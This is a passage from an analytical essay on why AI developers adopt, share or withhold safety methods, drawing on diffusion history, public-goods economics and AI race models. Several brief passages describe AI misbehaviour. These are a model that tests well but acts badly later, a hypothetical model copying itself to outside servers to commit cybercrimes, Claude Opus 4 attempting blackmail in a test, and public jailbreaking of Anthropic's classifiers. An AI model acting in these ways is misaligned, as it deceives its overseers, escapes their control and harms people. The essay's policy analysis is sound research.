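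The two cases need different remedies. Training, shared code and advice could speed up adoption of the first technique. For the second, they would only make adoption reach its limit sooner, and raising that limit requires making the technique cheaper or more rewarding to use. A count of safety frameworks, for example, doesn't show whether the developers without one are late or have decided it isn't worth having. Mistral and Z.ai had promised one, which suggests they were late, but both had missed their own deadline by more than a year.

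Smooth curves are also poorly suited to so few companies. With 12 developers, each adoption raises the total by more than eight percentage points, and the rise from 10% to 90% runs from the second adopter to the eleventh. A logistic curve has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit a handful of steps closely without predicting the next one. Developers also sometimes act together. Sixteen of them signed the same promise at the Seoul summit, and a new law can give many companies the same deadline.

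Combining different groups into one curve adds further distortion. Griliches pointed out that the sum of several logistic curves is not usually logistic, and that an area made up of unlike parts appears to adopt more slowly than its parts do. In Ohio as a whole, b was 0.69, but it was higher in seven of the state's nine farming districts and reached 1.25 in one. A single curve for all AI developers would mix companies that keep their weights private with those that publish them, and companies under Chinese rules with those under American ones. With so few cases, it is more useful to date each adoption and ask what changed for that developer at the time.

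### When the benefit is that nothing happens

Most safety techniques are preventive, which makes them harder to judge than a new seed. Rogers (*Diffusion of preventive innovations*, 2002) describes a preventive innovation as one that usually requires action now to avoid an unwanted condition later. He finds that such innovations spread rather slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives burglar alarms and flood insurance as examples. The reward may also be invisible, since a homeowner rarely learns that an alarm deterred a burglar.

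Almost no farmer planted the whole crop with hybrid corn on the first try. A farmer could learn enough by planting it in one field and comparing that field with the next at harvest. A safeguard might halve a developer's chance of a serious accident from 2% a year to 1% (again, invented figures). A developer with the safeguard would then have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without an accident, compared with 82% for a developer without it. Neither would learn much about the safeguard from its own experience. This slows diffusion in both models, because users have no success to show others and non-users cannot easily estimate what they would gain.

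Scurvy prevention is a famous example of a known method spreading slowly. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the crew of one of his four ships, and they stayed healthy. On the other three ships, 110 of 278 sailors had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice for all its crews until 1795, although, as Rogers notes, it readily accepted new ships and guns in the meantime. The difficulty of seeing prevention work cannot fully explain the delay, because deaths from scurvy were easy to count. Rival remedies also had supporters, and James Lind, the naval doctor who repeated the test in 1747, had little standing in his field.

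Surgery is a closer comparison, because two advances reached the same profession within about twenty years of each other. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton demonstrated anaesthesia on a patient in Boston. Surgeons in London and Paris were using it by mid-December, and within seven years nearly every hospital in Britain and America had adopted it. Joseph Lister had sharply reduced deaths from infection by cleaning hands, instruments and wounds with carbolic acid. He published this antiseptic method in 1867, but it took a generation to become routine. Two decades after he published it, surgeons at the Boston hospital where Morton gave his demonstration were still washing their hands carelessly.

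Gawande (2013), in *Slow Ideas*, rejects several explanations for why surgeons adopted anaesthesia faster than antiseptics. Both could attract paying patients, both conflicted with what surgeons believed, and both were awkward to use. That leaves two differences. Pain was visible and immediate, while germs were invisible and did their damage after the operation. Anaesthesia also made surgeons' work calmer, while the antiseptic, carbolic acid, burned their hands.

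The burned hands fit the threshold model well, although Gawande presents his account as an alternative to an economic explanation. Antisepsis hurt the surgeon, while most of the benefit went to the patient. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of invisibility, because antisepsis was both harder to see working and more unpleasant for the surgeon. Many AI safeguards have both disadvantages too. A misuse filter, for example, annoys some customers every day, and most of the people it protects will never know that it did.

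The invisibility of germs also can't explain why Lister's method spread faster in some countries than in others, since germs were equally invisible in all of them. Cross reports in *Early Medical Teaching in Bristol* that by 1875 German surgeons were enthusiastic about the method and French surgeons lukewarm, while few in England applied it thoroughly.

Some of the apparent delay depends on what counts as adoption. In 1882 Andrews, a Chicago surgeon, asked colleagues in three American cities about antisepsis. He reports in *The Present State of Opinion on Antiseptic Surgery in the United States* that most American surgeons accepted the main principles but not all of Lister's procedures. Andrews himself used Lister's carbolic spray only when opening a body cavity, and thought his own variations worked better. Under a strict definition he would not count as an adopter, although his patients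 got much of the benefit. The same problem arises with an AI developer that runs some of the recommended tests but skips the expensive ones.

Most of the evidence on how preventive measures spread comes from health. *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations* lists habits that prevent cyber-attacks among the few other cases studied this way, and these are closer to AI developers protecting their model weights. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes the evidence that a cautious adopter of AI safety techniques would have to rely on. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act compatibly with human values, has to show that certain failures will not occur, and one good test result cannot show that. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack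 test of its main claim.

The sample was small, and Navaie coded all of it alone. The study also measures the quality of published evidence, not developers' reasons for waiting. But if developers hold back because they doubt a technique works, independent replication would speed adoption as well as improve the science.

Unlike Lister, AI developers can stage the event they want to prevent, as often as they like. Anthropic attacked its own classifiers, and FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking each company's safeguards. Results like these make a filter's benefit about as visible as a larger harvest. Slower or rarer dangers are much harder to stage, such as a model that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards. If visibility matters as much as Gawande thinks, jailbreak defences should spread faster than protections against that kind of failure.

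### Know-how and the people who carry it

A published method may leave out much of what people need to make it work. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down, like a baker's sense of when the dough is ready. *Lord Lister*, an admiring account of the surgeon's career, attributes the failure of antisepsis in London to a lack of it. Few of the London surgeons who tried the method had trained under Lister. They left the dressings to others and skipped precautions, and their patients did badly. The method worked in Scotland, where Lister had taught many doctors.

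The failures in London then slowed the method's spread. Onlookers thought they were watching Lister's technique fail and concluded that it didn't work. In the epidemic model, contact with a user always encourages adoption, but in practice contact with an incompetent user can discourage it.

Lister's supporters had an obvious motive for this explanation. Lister said that surgeons who got worse results had not followed his rules, and Cross quotes an observer who agreed after watching surgeons in Edinburgh and London. A defender can make that claim about any method, including a useless one. The claim is more believable here because the trained surgeons succeeded, but their hospitals and patients may also have differed from those of the Londoners.

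AI safeguards could fail in the same way. To tell a badly copied safeguard from a missing one, researchers would need to see inside the companies, or at least compare developers that received hands-on help with those that had only the paper.

Developers also need people who can understand an outside method and adapt it, a skill that economists call absorptive capacity. Hybrid corn required this skill because someone had to breed new varieties for each area, which is why Griliches called it "an invention of a method of inventing". Public research stations did much of that work. One district in Florida got hybrids before any of its neighbours, which Griliches attributes to a single scientist at the state's station, F. H. Hull. Similarly, a developer has to train and tune a misuse classifier for its own models and customers, so a company with a small safety team might be unable to build one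 even if it knows exactly what a rival has built.

Hospitals can differ widely in how quickly they adopt even cheap, well-known treatments. *Technology Diffusion and Productivity Growth in Health Care* (Skinner and Staiger, 2015) studied 2.8 million heart-attack patients in the United States between 1986 and 2004. Hospitals that quickly adopted cost-effective treatments such as aspirin and beta blockers had much better results. Survival improved three times as much at hospitals that sped up their adoption as at those that slowed down. Since aspirin is neither secret nor expensive, differences in management and skill are a natural explanation, but this comparison can't rule out others.

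The closest AI parallel to a research station is SaferAI's help with G42's safety framework, which later scored higher than those of much larger companies. This suggests that outside experts can make up for a developer's lack of experience, at least in drafting a policy. However, this is a single case, and SaferAI also did the scoring.

Hiring can spread tacit knowledge that publication does not, because people take it with them when they change jobs. For example, Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human feedback while at OpenAI, and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, another co-author, went from DeepMind to OpenAI and in 2024 to Anthropic. All three companies use the method. But the paper was public, and developers with no such link to it also adopted the method, so these careers don't show that hiring was necessary. A better test would take a technique that its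 inventor had described only in outline, and check whether developers that hired from the original team got it working sooner than the rest.

Hiring can also move a skill without spreading it, because a developer that loses a researcher may lose the skill too, whereas one that publishes a paper keeps it. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the company dissolved the team he had co-led, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

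## When is a safety method a public good that developers underadopt?

A developer that has the paper, staff and know-how to run a safety method may still not use it, because most of the benefit would go to other people. Writers on AI policy often explain this by calling AI safety a public good. They apply the term to knowledge of how a method works, to the prevention of harm, and to the public trust that all developers rely on. These three fit the definition to different degrees and affect a developer's choice differently.

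### Knowledge, protection and trust

Economists test a supposed public good for rivalry (whether one party's use leaves less for others) and exclusion (whether anyone can shut others out).

Knowledge of a safety method is non-rival, meaning that one developer's use of it doesn't leave less for others, and its inventor can exclude others only by keeping it secret. But using that knowledge takes computing power, research money and specialist staff, which Blomquist and colleagues point out are both rival and excludable. For example, an engineer who spends the year tuning one company's filter can't also spend it tuning another's.

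Some safety knowledge also makes models more capable. According to Blomquist and colleagues, developers can separate incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content from capability, but can't easily do so with much alignment research or anything that makes a model more reliable. Companies and governments have more reason to keep methods that also improve capability to themselves, so these methods are less likely to become public goods. Developers are also most likely to adopt them without outside pressure, because they improve the product.

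The protection a safety method provides comes closest to the textbook definition of a public good. If a filter stops someone from getting help with a biological weapon, everyone in the target city is safer. One resident's safety takes nothing from another's, and the developer can't charge residents for the protection or withhold it from those who don't pay. Protection from smaller harms fits the definition less well. A filter that blocks a fake nude image protects one identifiable person, so its benefit is an ordinary externality rather than a public good. The developer's incentive is the same in both cases, because the people protected may never have been customers.

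Public trust is mostly non-rival, because one company's sales to trusting customers don't use it up. Whether a developer can keep others from benefiting from the trust it earns depends on whether customers can tell developers apart. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that they can do this fairly well for everyday reliability, using reviews and public tests of how often models make things up. They can't do it for rare disasters, because no product has a track record on those. A careless developer therefore benefits from trust that careful ones earned, and if it has an accident, all of them could lose their customers. American nuclear companies learned this from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, and then began to police one another.

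### The adoption condition

A developer gains from adopting a method if

v + sL ≥ c

Here v is the value the method adds to the product, L is the expected harm it avoids, s is the share of that harm the developer would have borne, and c is the cost, including any delay to a release. Society as a whole gains if

v + L ≥ c

Developers underadopt a method when its benefits exceed its cost for society but not for them. In an invented example, a method has v = 5, L = 100, s = 0.1 and c = 30, in millions of dollars a year. The developer would gain 15, with 5 from a better product and 10 from avoided harm. This is less than the cost of 30, so the developer declines. Society would gain 105 for the same 30. The table shows how much each term would have to change, with the others fixed, for the developer to adopt the method.

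| Term | Now | Developer adopts at | What might move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| v, product value | 5 | 20 or more | Customers pay more for a safer model |
| s, share of harm borne | 0.1 | 0.25 or more | The developer has to pay for more of the damage |
| L, harm avoided | 100 | 250 or more | The method improves, or models become more dangerous |
| c, cost | 30 | 15 or less | Engineers make the method cheaper, or rivals accept the same delay |

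Growing danger does little to make a developer adopt the method, because each extra 10 of harm adds only 1 to the developer's benefit. If L rose to 240, spending 30 would bring society a benefit of 245 but the developer only 29, so the developer would still decline.

Making a method cheaper gets it adopted much sooner. Anthropic's more efficient misuse classifiers, for example, greatly reduced one part of c. The cost of building and maintaining a filter like this may still deter a company. A filter can also have a negative v if it turns away legitimate customers. With v at −5, the developer in the example would adopt only if c fell to 5.

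When v alone exceeds c, the other terms don't matter, which is probably why learning from human feedback spread so widely. The condition applies to each part of a technique separately, so a developer can adopt the part that improves the product and skip the rest.

Using the same c for the developer and for society is a simplification that makes the gap look too small. Suppose 20 of the 30 is revenue lost because the release comes two months late. If those customers buy from a rival in the meantime, the developer loses 20 but society loses little, so the social cost is nearer to 10. The value v can make the gap look too large when it consists of customers taken from a competitor. No one can confidently measure L for the worst dangers. The condition is more useful for locating a disagreement about a method than for settling it.

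### Product accidents and third-party accidents

Whether competition makes AI safer depends largely on whom accidents harm. Trout separates product accidents, which harm a developer's customers, from accidents that harm third parties. Trout also separates small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million. A chatbot that gives a customer bad advice causes a small product accident, while a coding agent that introduces a bug and shuts down a client's whole platform causes a large one. As an example of a large third-party accident, Trout imagines a model copying itself to outside servers during testing and committing several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

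Customers respond to product accidents by leaving or by refusing to use the model for important work, so preventing these accidents adds directly to v. Banks, for example, hesitate to use a model in their core business if it invents facts, and a developer that solved this problem would win many of them as clients. In the simplest economic models, where buyers know how risky a product is, market pressure can partly or wholly replace legal liability. Real buyers know less, and Trout reports that firms then tend to take too little care even of their own customers.

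People outside the market, such as bystanders harmed by a cyber-attack, can't take their business elsewhere because they were never customers. Only the law and the developer's conscience give it a reason to protect them, and the law deals poorly with many AI harms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. Even a developer that is fully liable by law has a small s if victims can't show which model hurt them, or if it has too few assets to pay for a disaster.

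Rare accidents make this worse, because a company may go bankrupt long before one happens. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which either low profits or accident claims can make a firm fail. If claims are the main threat, the firm may take more care than is efficient. If low profits are the main threat, it takes less care than its limited assets alone would explain. Trout places most AI start-ups in the second group. They lose money quickly and their investors expect fast growth, so falling behind a competitor threatens them more immediately than a rare catastrophe does.

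Competition can also reduce safety research by dividing the market. Research is mostly a fixed cost that a company pays before it sells anything, and a developer with a tenth of the market has far fewer sales from which to recover that cost than one with half.

Some evidence suggests that developers neglect rare accidents that harm third parties. Trout cites news reports of companies rushing their dangerous-capability tests or finishing them after release. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research prioritized more or much more. Fewer chose "much more" when the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which Trout reads as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. But a change of wording is weak evidence for that, and researchers' opinions don't measure spending. Studies of pollution don't settle the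 general point about competition. One found that firms in concentrated industries spent more on pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, and insurers would benefit if governments accepted this argument and required insurance. The company did not fund the paper. The scorecards of developers' practices, which have no connection to insurers, are loosely consistent with the argument, since human feedback has spread much further than dangerous-capability testing.

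### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Many businesses rent an AI model from a developer and adapt it, so both companies can work on its safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes this arrangement mathematically, with one provider and several competing firms that use its model. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers but the provider's does not.

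Events happen in a fixed order. The provider decides how much safety training to do. Each firm bargains with the provider over a fee, decides how much further safety training to do itself, and then chooses how much to sell. The provider's training helps all the firms, while a firm's own training helps only that firm but suits its business better. Accidents become rarer as the amount of safety training grows, with diminishing returns. A firm's cost per unit sold is

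a + b / nᵝ

where n is the effective amount of safety training behind the firm's version of the model, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b sets how expensive accidents are, and β sets how quickly training reduces them.

Tsoy finds that competing firms do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of the extra customers come from other agencies. The agency gains from these customers, but the industry as a whole doesn't. In Tsoy's formulas, when four firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), each firm's profit is twice as sensitive to its own costs as the industry's profit is. If doubling the training halves the accident costs, each firm does about 41% more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit.

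Although the four firms in the same example do more safety training than the industry would choose, Tsoy calculates that they fall about 6% short of the level that is best for firms and consumers together. They would exceed that level only if there were more of them or their products were more alike. This measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the true shortfall could be larger. In some cases, stronger competition lowers total safety training, because it leaves firms with less profit to protect.

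The provider's safety training benefits every firm, but the provider can recover that benefit only through fees, and bargaining gives it only part of what the firms gain. Suppose each side has equal bargaining power, the firms pay a flat subscription, and the amount of general training that carries over to their businesses is only the square root of what the provider does. Then, as long as the firms also do some training themselves, the provider does about a quarter of the safety training that would maximize the industry's profits. The firms would pay for more if they could act together, but each negotiates alone.

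Tsoy shows how v in the adoption condition can be positive even for a provider that bears none of the harm, because customers pay more for access to a safer model. Tsoy also gives a reason for v to be too low. The analysis excludes catastrophes. It covers errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training and fall on a firm that can count them. The harm from an AI model helping a stranger build a weapon would not become steadily rarer with training or fall on a firm that could count it.

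### The sum, the weakest and the best

How much harm one developer can avoid often depends on what the others do. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed that a community's supply of a public good is the sum of what its members contribute. For some goods, the supply is instead the smallest contribution, and for others the largest. On a low-lying island where each family maintains a stretch of the sea wall, everyone's protection from flooding depends on the lowest stretch. If several teams look for a vaccine, the best result may be the only one that matters.

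Suppose three developers put 8, 5 and 2 units of effort into safety. Total safety is 15 if their efforts add up, 8 if it depends only on the most careful developer, and 2 if it depends only on the least careful. Two more units from the most careful developer would raise total safety to 17 in the first case and 10 in the second, but leave it at 2 in the third.

These rules also change who adopts. The table below covers five developers with the earlier values of v = 5, s = 0.1 and c = 30, assuming their adoption could prevent harm of at most 500.

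| Rule | Harm prevented | One developer's gain from adopting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 for each adopter | 15, whatever the others do | Nobody adopts |
| Weakest link | 500, but only if all five adopt | 55 if the other four adopt, otherwise 5 | All adopt, or none do |
| Best shot | 500 as soon as one adopts | 55 if nobody else has adopted, otherwise 5 | One adopts and the others don't |

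With a weakest-link good, a developer that holds back ruins the result for itself as well as for everyone else. Theory therefore predicts the least free-riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this prediction with people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

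AI safety includes all of these cases. Harm from everyday accidents mostly adds up across companies, since each company's model causes its own accidents. Misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, because an attacker can choose the model that is easiest to fool. In FAR.AI's test, the strong safeguards of two leading models protected the public less than they seemed to, because two other models were easy to break, though the safeguards still gave some protection if the well-guarded models were more capable. Inventing a new method is a best-shot good. Blomquist and colleagues use the example of mathematically proving that a system behaves correctly, since one breakthrough could serve every developer, and they suggest concentrating resources on such problems.

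Developers differ more than volunteers in an experiment do, which makes the weakest-link case more fragile. Suppose one of the five bears only 4% of the harm instead of 10%. It gains at most 25, against a cost of 30, so it won't adopt. The other four then can't prevent any harm by adopting and would gain only 5 each, so they won't adopt either. In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI run strong filters even though attackers can use other developers' models. The filters probably bring them other benefits, such as the confidence of business customers or protection from blame.

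Free-riding can also be a problem in the best-shot case if the effort is expensive. It does no damage in the table because one adopter is enough. But if the method first required research costing 200, no developer would pay for it alone to gain 55, although society would gain 505.

### Racing

Part of c is delay, and how much a delay hurts a developer depends on how fast its rivals are moving. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described the best-known model of this pressure in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In the model, several teams race to build a transformative AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to apply, from none to complete. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that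 would leave every team with nothing.

The outcome depends on the leader's advantage and on how much teams mind losing. Call the gap in capability between the top two teams g, the leader's safety q, and the teams' enmity e. An enmity of 0 means that a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely, and 1 means that it considers this as bad as a disaster. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the runner-up can win only by cutting its safety to just below q − g, and its expected payoff is then about q − g. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is q(1 − e). The leader stays ahead as long as the runner-up does no better by cutting corners, so it can afford a safety level of

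q = g / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader applies a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. With a gap of 0.4 as well, the leader can be completely safe.

Additional teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At full enmity, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

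The model is deliberately extreme. It has one prize and one finish line, every safety measure slows a team down, and teams choose only once. Real developers release several AI models a year, and some safety methods take them almost no time. Other theoretical models relax these assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, models a race over many rounds in which careful developers spend more and advance more slowly, while careless ones risk a setback that affects only them.

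Gan (2026) tries to quantify the forces behind an AI race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three developers divide their computing between research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies, but each counts only its own loss. In the model, racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint profits.

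Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe, before a developer accepts it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, while a racing developer requires about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Most of that, 0.075, comes from the prospect of losing market position to rivals. Another 0.005 comes from ignoring other companies' losses, and 0.0025 from impatience for profits.

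That last figure is not a measurement, because Gan chose the value of a head start so that the model's developers would put half of their computing into capability research. The contest has to account for whatever the other two forces don't explain. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, as in the model's starting scenario, Gan estimates that the contest explains 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it. If the starting risk is 25%, the contest explains 44%.

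A race can also cancel part of the benefit of a safety method. In Gan's model, requiring every developer to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The chance would fall further, but developers respond by putting 75% of their computing into capability research instead of 50%, because safety research makes speeding up less dangerous. L in the adoption condition can therefore be smaller than a test of the method on its own would suggest.

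In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants ran a simple race in which they repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Choices did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% groups, although the experimenters had expected safer play at 90%. Participants' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices.

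The 338 participants in the main analysis were, however, more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and those behind chose it more often than those ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of position was weak in some versions of the analysis. The participants were also playing a short game, without a company board, investors or regulators. Still, the result casts doubt on any policy that relies only on raising s, because people kept taking risks when they would bear the setback themselves.

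### The case against underadoption

Some economists and developers would argue that the market already supplies most of the safety people want. Customers pay for reliability, and Tsoy's model shows that they can reward a provider for it even when the provider bears none of the harm. Insurers have started to sell cover for AI errors, which suggests that businesses care about such errors. Trout, who believes that developers neglect catastrophes, finds little evidence of a market failure for small product accidents. A safety method that developers sell as reliability also protects outsiders to some extent, because a model that follows instructions well is easier to control.

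This is a good argument about accidents that customers notice, but it doesn't cover cases in which customers want the harmful product. People who used xAI's Grok to "undress" others in photographs were satisfied users, and the people in the photographs had no say. The argument also doesn't cover dangers that show up only once, after years in which the safe and unsafe products looked the same to buyers.

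A different objection is that founders care about more than profit. Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders have warned about catastrophic AI for years, which may help explain their companies' lead on the scorecards. Concern for others works in the adoption condition like a larger s, and modest concern can be enough. The developer in the example would adopt if it weighed harm to strangers about 17% as heavily as harm to itself, since the 90 that falls on strangers would then add 15 to its benefit from adopting.

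Well-meaning founders can still make dangerous choices. A founder has high enmity if they believe that the first company to build very powerful AI will decide humanity's future, and that competitors would decide it badly. In the race model, this belief lowers safety just as greed would. Trout thinks many industry leaders sincerely hold it.

Well-meaning developers can also make mistakes. In what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, any one of several well-meaning people can take a risky step alone, so the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one releases such a model is about 40%. Trout adds that young industries tend to attract overconfident founders. Developers have also retreated from promises to pause, which suggests that their concern about safety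 has limits under competition.

The last objection is that developers fear disaster for themselves, since a catastrophe that destroyed the company, or everyone, would leave it nothing to gain from having won. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that can each choose any speed from a full stop to an all-out race. If the more advanced firm's AI gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is high enough, holding back to let safety research catch up is a stable outcome and racing is not. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms also favour restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this kind of pacing.

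Fear therefore gives a developer a reason for restraint, but only against dangers that threaten its own business. It gives no reason to prevent, for example, a cyber-attack on a hospital that nobody can trace to the developer's model. Developers also have to agree that the risk is high, and their leaders disagree widely about this. Fudenberg and Koh find that both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate levels of risk. A developer can then hold back if it expects its rival to do so, but will race if it expects a race.

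## Do rival developers share safety methods, and what holds them back?

A developer that expects its rivals to be careful has more reason to be careful itself, so it might gain by sharing its safety methods with them. Explaining a method costs little compared with the research it has already paid for. But sharing also means giving up the advantage of being the method's only user. The size of that advantage depends on how firms keep the gains from their inventions.

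### How firms keep the gains from an innovation

The British company EMI invented the CAT scanner and began selling it in the United States in 1973. It lost the lead to later entrants within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* uses cases like this to explain why inventors often lose to imitators.

Much depends on how easily others can copy the invention. Patents protect new chemicals and simple mechanical devices fairly well. Rivals can often design around other patents at modest cost, and patents protect manufacturing processes especially poorly. Secrecy works only if a company can sell the product without revealing how it works. A company that can rely on neither may still have a head start from being first.

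Who profits from an innovation also depends on who owns the complementary assets, which are the other things a company needs to make money from it, such as factories, sales staff and repair services. If the innovation is hard to copy, the inventor has time to build or hire them. Otherwise, much of the profit goes to companies that already have them. Hospitals that bought a scanner needed training and servicing, which established medical suppliers were better placed than EMI to provide.

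In 1994 Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh asked 1,478 research units of American manufacturing firms for what share of their innovations each kind of protection had been effective. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000) reports the average responses.

| Protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Complementary manufacturing | 46% | 43% |
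| Complementary sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Patents ranked last for both products and processes, and secrecy ranked first for processes. A safety method is usually more like a new process than a new product, because customers buy the model and not the method that made it safer.

### What AI developers rely on

AI developers can keep secrets more easily than most manufacturers. Customers who use a model over the internet see its answers but not its training or the filters around it. Publishing the weights exposes more, though not the training data or the steps that produced the model.

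A paper or a departing employee can permanently reveal a method, and its inventor then has little control over it. Teece gives the simplex method, an algorithm for solving certain planning problems, as an example of technology that is almost impossible to protect. Most AI safety methods are also algorithms, or ways of organising work.

Patents seem to be only a small obstacle to sharing. Google holds an American patent on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, but its rivals have built their businesses on that design anyway. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party doesn't threaten it, make claims against it, or harm it or its users. The exception for harm is vague enough to leave OpenAI some discretion. There has been no prominent case of one developer suing another for copying a safeguard, and such a case would be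 hard to prove because the copying would take place inside the rival's data centre.

Patent pledges do little to help AI safety methods spread, because patents hardly held them back. Pledges mattered more for car makers. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let competitors use its patent for free, and they could see how to make one by looking at it. A developer with permission to copy a misuse classifier still has to work out how to build it.

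Complementary assets, the other resources a company needs to make use of a method, probably protect AI developers better than patents do. A good misuse classifier needs computing power, specialist staff and examples of real attacks. A company with hundreds of millions of users sees far more attacks than a small one. The larger company can publish its classifier's design but keep the examples, so it gives away less than it appears to and rivals benefit less.

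### Reasons to withhold

A company known as the safest seller may lose customers if its rivals become equally safe. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus et al., 2025), based on interviews with employees of self-driving car companies, found that these companies rarely share crash data partly because they regard safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than as something for everyone's benefit. Buyers of self-driving cars care a lot about crashes, however, while AI customers have little reason to pay extra for preventing catastrophes. AI developers should therefore have a stronger competitive motive to withhold methods that improve reliability than methods that prevent catastrophes.

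Some safety methods also make models more capable. Scalable oversight, for example, is research into how people can supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check directly. A developer can use the same techniques to train a model to do those tasks better, so publishing them may help a rival build a stronger product. A company can also use this risk as an excuse to withhold a method, because few outsiders can judge how much a secret method would help a competitor.

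Other methods work less well once they are public. Attackers who know which phrases trigger a filter can avoid them, and developers may train on published test questions, by accident or on purpose, which makes the results meaningless. But computer security experts have long published the design of a defence and kept only the key secret. Anthropic took a similar approach with its misuse classifiers. It published the general method, and in February 2025 it invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Some participants got through, and Anthropic learned where the system was weak before it used such classifiers in a product.

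Publishing evidence of a danger can also bring lawsuits and bad publicity. A company that publishes research on how its chatbot harms users creates a record that it knew about the harm. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer during a test, and many news stories presented this as a problem with Claude. The next month Anthropic published tests in which many of its competitors' models did the same. A competitor that had run the same test without publishing the results would have avoided the bad press.

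Some safety research stays unpublished because turning an internal result into a paper takes weeks, and many results seem too small to be worth the effort. An outsider who sees no paper can't tell whether the company is hiding a method, is too busy to describe it, or never had one.

### Reasons to publish

Many good researchers want other people to read and cite their work, so a company that forbids publication may have trouble hiring them. Publishing can also influence regulation, because governments tend to start with existing documents. A developer whose practice becomes the legal minimum has less to change than its competitors. Safety frameworks, for example, began as Anthropic's own policy, and some laws now require them.

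Sharing safety methods also helps protect a developer from the consequences of a rival's accident, since a disaster at one company could bring distrust and strict regulation on all of them. Leading developers therefore have a reason to help the weakest, but each would prefer that another leader do it.

Outsiders may also do free work on a published method, such as finding flaws, making it cheaper or training students to use it. A company that keeps its method secret has to do all of this itself.

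### What developers publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made the largest count of published work. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 with corporate authors and 795 with academic ones. These topics made up a somewhat larger share of the companies' papers than of the universities'.

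Leading companies publish safety research, and other researchers use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Citations partly reflect fame, but these counts do not support the idea that companies publish only trivial results.

The companies' papers increasingly focused on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or invented facts. Strauss and colleagues suggest that commercial incentives partly explain the low corporate share, since a company may not want to publicise harm caused by a product it is selling. Academics had a similarly low share without that motive, but they also lack the necessary data, because only developers have records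 of how people use their models and what goes wrong.

The gap matters for the spread of safety methods because a developer can learn from published papers how to train a model, but learns much less about what happened after another company released one. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to records of what happens after release, with some legal protection for the companies that provide them.

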